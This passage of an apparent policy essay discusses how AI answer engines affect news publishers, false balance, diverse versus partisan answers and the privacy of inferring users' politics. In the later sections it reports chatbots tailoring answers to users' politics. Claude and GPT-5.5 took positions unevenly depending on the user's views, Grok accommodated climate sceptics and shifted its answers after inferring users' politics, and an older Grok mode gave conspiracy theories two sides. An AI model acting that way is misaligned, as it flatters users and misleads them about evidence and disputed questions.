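Publishers also worry that blocking AI will make them less visible in search results. The Conversation's *AI Search Tools and Chatbots May Make New Zealand News Less Visible* (2024) reports that this happened to the publisher Stuff on Google and Microsoft after it blocked ChatGPT from training on its stories. This is weak evidence that the block caused the drop, since ChatGPT belongs to a different company and both search engines were changing at the time. The British ban on ranking penalties addresses this worry for Google, but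 a newspaper that opts out would still be missing from the AI summary.

### Payment and public alternatives

Payment from AI companies would let publishers stay in the answers and earn money from them. Some large publishers, including News Corp, the *Financial Times* and Axel Springer, have signed deals with AI companies, while the *New York Times* has sued OpenAI and Microsoft. Private deals favour publishers big enough to negotiate. As The Conversation notes, they also don't guarantee how a publisher's work will appear in the answers.

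Governments could make payment compulsory. *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a French press association's request for such an order. In a non-binding report, the European Parliament has called for collective licensing. Publishers would then negotiate as a group, which would help with the dilemma above. The CMA said in January that it would wait 12 months before deciding on payment terms (CMA, *Improving the way Google delivers search services in the UK*, 2026), but in June it said it might act sooner.

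How a scheme divides the money matters as much as who pays. In a small IPPR test with 100 British news questions, the most cited outlet received 34% of citations to journalism. Payment per citation would give that outlet about a third of the money and the least cited outlets almost nothing. A scheme meant to protect diversity would have to pay small outlets more than their share of citations, for example by funding reporters in places with no other newspaper.

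Governments can support publishers with public money, without involving Google. Interface recommends more public funding for journalism and points to Denmark, which subsidises private news outlets. Subsidies would keep more outlets open, but an answer engine could still leave them out of its answers. Governments would also need to stay out of decisions about which outlets deserve support.

A public broadcaster could also run its own answer engine and instruct it to set out the main positions on any disputed policy. A single newspaper could build one from its archive, but it would mostly reflect that newspaper's outlook, so several papers with different politics would do better to build one together. Either engine would probably run on an existing company's model and share some of that model's gaps. Attracting users may be the bigger problem, and a slot on the CMA's proposed choice screen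 would be an inexpensive way to find out how many people want such a service.

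## When do diverse answers cost users accuracy or choice?

Diverse answers reduce accuracy when they present a claim that the evidence contradicts as one reasonable view among several. They limit users' choice when a company or government imposes them on people who knowingly want something else. Both effects depend on the topic, so a rule that suits abortion could do harm if it also covered vaccines.

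### How balance can mislead

*False balance* means presenting two sides as equally supported when the evidence strongly favours one. The best-known study of it, *Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004), sampled 636 articles on global warming published in four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. Of the 340 that dealt with whether humans contribute to warming, 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that they do and the view that natural variation explains it all. Another 35% mentioned both views but emphasised the human contribution, the coverage closest to what scientists thought.

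That study counted articles, so it can't show what readers came to believe about the experts. *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (Koehler, 2016) tested this with 393 Americans. Everyone saw a table showing what percentage of a panel of economists agreed with a statement, disagreed or were uncertain. Some also read a comment from one economist on each side.

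On one statement, that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules, 93% of the economists agreed and 2% disagreed. On lopsided issues like this, people who read the two comments perceived less agreement among the economists and were less likely to think they agreed enough to guide government policy, even though the readers could see the exact percentages. The comments made little difference on issues where the economists were divided.

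The effect was modest, and few people feel strongly about carbon taxes. But Koehler also reviews earlier experiments in which newspaper articles that included the discredited claim of a link between vaccines and autism made readers think experts disagreed more.

Equal space is therefore a poor rule for factual questions. Space in proportion to expert opinion would be better, but with a split of 93 to 2, the dissenters would get about four words in a 200-word answer. The BBC and the American broadcaster NPR instead tell their journalists to make clear which view has stronger evidence. Northwestern University's *The Dangers of Balanced Climate Change Reporting* describes an experiment in which stating the expert consensus led people to give less weight to climate change deniers.

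Statements about expert consensus may correct people's beliefs about what experts think without changing their own views. *The “Gateway Belief” illusion* cites one study in which messages about the consensus did not change beliefs about climate change and another in which they did not increase support for climate policies.

### Do chatbots give false balance?

Researchers do not seem to have repeated Koehler's experiment with chatbot answers, but they have tested whether models produce false balance. Cheon (2026), in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, asked three small open models about climate change, vaccines and evolution while a simulated user expressed increasing doubt. None shifted to false balance. Meta's Llama model used almost three times as much language asserting the consensus on climate change when the user was strongly sceptical.

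On vaccines, however, Llama's rebuttals of myths became slightly weaker. After five sceptical messages about climate change, it also stated facts less firmly, although it corrected myths more firmly. These results come mostly from counting phrases, and the models are much smaller than those behind the main chatbots.

*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* tested newer models from six companies. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six gave firm answers whatever the user's views, and Grok accommodated climate sceptics the most. *Just Asking Questions* (2025) reported that the "Fun Mode" in an older version of Grok consistently treated conspiracy theories as having two sides. Most current chatbots therefore seem to avoid false balance on well-known topics, but a badly drafted diversity rule could introduce it.

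Chatbots can also make the opposite mistake and hide a real dispute. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) lists this "false consensus" as a form of bias alongside false balance. Li and colleagues add that greater accuracy can make the problem worse, because people who learn to trust a chatbot on facts may stop checking its answers to questions that are still open.

### Three questions and three answers

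The table shows what accuracy, neutrality and diversity would each require on three questions.

| Question | Accuracy | Neutrality | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do vaccines cause autism? | A plain no, with the evidence | The same answer whatever the user's politics | An explanation of why some people think they do |
| Do minimum wages reduce employment? | The range of findings and what they depend on | No preference for studies that suit one party | The main competing explanations |
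| Should abortion be legal? | Correct facts about law and medicine | No verdict | The main positions, each with its reasons |

**Vaccines.** A good short answer might read:

> No. Large studies have found no link between vaccines and autism, and the evidence against a link is strongest for the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. Some parents suspect a link because signs of autism often become noticeable at about the age when children get vaccinated.

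This answer explains the belief without giving it equal space. According to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention page *Autism and Vaccines*, about half of surveyed parents of autistic children think vaccines played a role. Sorensen and colleagues' test could count such a popular view as "reasonable", but its popularity is only a reason to address it, not evidence that it is true.

**Minimum wages.** Here the accurate answer has to report disagreement:

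> Economists disagree about how raising the minimum wage affects employment. A small rise may eliminate few jobs or none, while a minimum that is high compared with local wages is more likely to reduce employment. Studies differ partly because nobody can observe what would have happened without the rise.

The minimum wage was one of the divided issues in Koehler's experiment. Of the economists polled, 38% agreed that a higher federal minimum wage would noticeably hurt the job prospects of low-skilled workers, 36% disagreed and 27% were uncertain. The poll is over ten years old, so a chatbot should look for newer evidence.

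Quoting one economist from each side would still leave out the 27% who were uncertain. Relying on a single expert would be worse. One panel member wrote that the evidence "now pretty decisively shows no employment effect", even though the panel split almost evenly on the question.

**Abortion.** No study can settle how much weight each value deserves, so the answer should explain the conflict:

> People disagree about how to weigh the life of the fetus against a woman's right to decide about her own body. Some would ban nearly all abortions because they believe life deserves full protection from conception. Others would allow abortion up to a certain stage because they think the fetus's claim to protection grows as the pregnancy progresses. Still others would leave the decision to the woman throughout. The law differs between countries and between American states.

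*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* found that GPT-5.5 declined to take a position in only 7% of its answers, while the other five models tested declined in 76% to 100%. The paper counted an answer as declining if it set out both sides without choosing one, so a model can decline often and still give good answers.

Unequal treatment is a bigger problem. Claude took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users but in about 3% of its answers to everyone else. GPT-5.5's answers to strongly liberal users clearly favoured legal abortion, while its answers to strongly conservative users averaged near the middle. The answer proposed above would be the same for every user.

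### Questions that mix facts and values

Many political questions don't fit into a single row of the table. Boykoff and Boykoff also measured newspaper coverage of what to do about global warming. ScienceBlog reports that 78% of articles gave balanced coverage of options ranging from cautious to urgent and from voluntary to mandatory. The researchers treated this as bias too. Inkstain's *Boykoff Revisited* (2008) objects that they confused what the science says with what people should do about it.

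Climate science can estimate how much warming to expect, but not how much today's taxpayers should spend to prevent it. Still, predictions and value judgments can't be separated completely, because someone who says a country can wait is also predicting how much damage the warming will do. An answer should therefore say which predictions are well supported and which are uncertain before discussing people's values.

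People also disagree about which questions have two sides. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, one participant rejected a balanced answer on school vouchers, writing that "There are not two sides of this coin", though most people would call vouchers a matter of policy and values.

### Who decides that a matter is settled?

Letting a government agency decide when chatbots should give diverse answers would be simple but risky, as the CDC's changed position on vaccines shows. The CDC previously stated that studies had shown "no link" between vaccines and autism, as quoted by Good Morning America. Its page now states that the claim "vaccines do not cause autism" is not evidence-based, because studies have not ruled out the possibility that they do. Scientists say the suggestion that vaccines may cause autism has no basis in evidence, according to Scientific American's *CDC Vaccine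 Website Promotes Antiscience Claims of Autism Ties*.

No study could meet the CDC's new standard, because research can show that any effect must be very small but can't prove that it is exactly zero. In spring 2026 the page still had the heading "Vaccines do not cause Autism", which a footnote attributed to an agreement with the chair of a Senate committee. *Cassidy Says He'll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency's Autism Statement* (Funk, 2026) reports that the agency revised the page again in July but kept the sentence about evidence.

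CBS News' *RFK Jr.'s quiet hunt for autism culprits stalls* (2026) reports that President Trump ordered a reduction in childhood vaccines in August, although the health secretary had produced no evidence of a link to autism. Many paediatricians now say they can no longer send families to the CDC for trustworthy information, according to Brown's *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump’s CDC on Vaccine Guidance* (2026). A law requiring chatbots to follow the CDC would have forced them to change their answers without any new evidence.

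Leaving the decision to the model is not much safer. *Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026) explains that models usually repeat mainstream science only because it dominates online material on technical subjects. A model that searches the web may also treat the CDC's page as authoritative.

Developers already make many decisions about which questions are settled when they write rules for political answers, but they disclose only part of the process. It would be better if each company published its list of settled questions, with the evidence for each, and relied on scientific bodies in several countries. Outsiders could then challenge an entry, and no single government could change it.

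Scientific consensus has sometimes been wrong. Doctors long blamed stomach ulcers mainly on stress and acid, until Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed in the 1980s that a bacterium caused most of them. In 2000 the American Academy of Pediatrics advised parents of babies at high risk of allergies to avoid peanuts until the age of three. A trial published in 2015 found that giving such babies peanut early reduced peanut allergy by about 80%.

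Giving dissenters equal space would be a bad way to guard against such mistakes. If 5 of every 100 claims that scientists consider settled are wrong, treating all 100 as open would mislead people about the other 95. A chatbot can instead report how strong the evidence is as well as how many experts agree. In 2005, it could have told parents that experts advised against peanuts but that no large trial had tested the advice. On vaccines and autism, it can point to large studies.

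### May adults choose a partisan assistant?

Adults are free to read partisan newspapers, and a socialist or a conservative may want an assistant that shares their values. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* proposes a standard for neutral AI but accepts that there are good arguments for AI built for advocacy. It argues only that the public also needs some models that people on all sides trust.

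The opposing view is that a choice is free only if the person knows the alternatives. Somebody who picks a chatbot advertised as conservative meets that condition, but somebody whose chatbot has adapted to their politics without telling them does not, and probably won't notice the change.

These views conflict less than they seem to, since the second is an objection to hidden partisanship. A company could offer a partisan assistant as long as users select the slant themselves, can easily see the main opposing arguments and can switch back. Someone who knowingly chooses an assistant that denies settled facts is a harder case. Adults are free to read pamphlets claiming that vaccines cause autism, but if they act on them, their children bear much of the risk, which weakens the argument from autonomy.

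### Mandate, default or option

Most people seem willing to accept balanced answers. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, participants rated their approval of answers on 20 disputed issues. When ratings were rescaled to run from 0 to 1, answers written from a participant's own side averaged about 0.75, balanced answers 0.68 or 0.69, and answers from the other side less than 0.5. But on abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for balanced answers than for answers from their own side.

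Participants rated single answers rather than choosing an assistant to use for months, so these ratings can't show how many would switch to a partisan one. They do suggest that a balanced default would annoy fewer people than companies might fear.

Defaults can be powerful because many people never change them. Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied an American company that began enrolling new employees in its pension plan automatically. Far more new employees took part than before, and many kept the default contribution rate and investment fund, which few employees had previously chosen. Keeping a default is therefore weak evidence that someone prefers it.

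In an invented example of how this affects the choice of policy, 700 of 1,000 users would prefer answers with several positions and 300 would prefer answers from their own side. Only one in ten users who dislike a setting changes it.

| Policy | Users who get several positions | Users who don't get what they prefer |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate with no way out | 1,000 | 300 |
| Default with an opt-out | 970 | 270 |
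| Option the user must find | 70 | 630 |

The option does worst on both counts. The default frustrates almost as many people as the mandate does, so a formal right to opt out isn't enough to protect choice. If the opt-out were a visible button and half of the dissatisfied users pressed it, only 150 people would not get what they preferred, and 850 would still get several positions.

For disputed policies and questions of value, it therefore seems best to give diverse answers by default, with an easy opt-out. A user can then ask for one side on a single question without changing every later answer. But the company that sets the default has a lot of influence, so auditors have good reason to check that the default doesn't favour one position.

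### Longer answers

Four positions with reasons take longer to read than one. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, people praised balanced answers for clarity and conciseness less often than they praised models' ordinary answers, even though each balanced answer had only a short paragraph for each side and a concluding sentence.

Longer answers also give a model more chances to make mistakes. If each claim has a 95% chance of being right and errors are independent, an answer with 5 claims will be entirely correct 77% of the time, but one with 20 claims only 36% of the time. Adding a position based on values increases this risk less than adding one that relies on its own statistics.

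Readers may also misunderstand which position an answer takes. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) found a noticeable gap between the position an AI took and the one people thought it had taken. If a user asks whether a false claim about vaccines is true, the answer should therefore begin with "no". On a disputed policy, the answer could give each main position one sentence and let the user open the full arguments. Few users would open them, but they would all learn that other positions exist.

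### The privacy cost of correcting for politics

A chatbot could try to broaden each user's outlook by presenting the arguments that person is least likely to have heard, but it would first have to work out the user's politics. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, simulated users made a few remarks about one topic, such as abortion, and then asked the model to place them on a political scale. On each of the three topics with a full range of views, all six models placed users with more liberal or pro-independence views higher on the scale. The scripted remarks were fairly explicit, so real conversations would probably be harder to interpret.

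Such guesses would often be wrong about a person's other opinions. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* found that many people combine liberal and conservative positions, and that views on labour unions and the death penalty hardly follow the main left-right divide. Someone who opposes abortion may support gun control, and a chatbot that assumed they opposed both would argue against a view they don't hold. Grok already makes such assumptions. After users had discussed only abortion, its answers on gun control also shifted towards their politics.

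A stored guess about someone's politics could also harm them if an employer or a government obtained it. EU data protection law generally requires companies to have explicit consent or another specific legal ground to process data about people's political opinions.

If a chatbot gives everyone the same broad answer, it doesn't have to infer their political views. Some users will have to read arguments they already know, but this is a minor drawback compared with building a political profile of every user. Anyone who wants a stronger challenge can ask for the best case against a particular view without saying whether they hold it.
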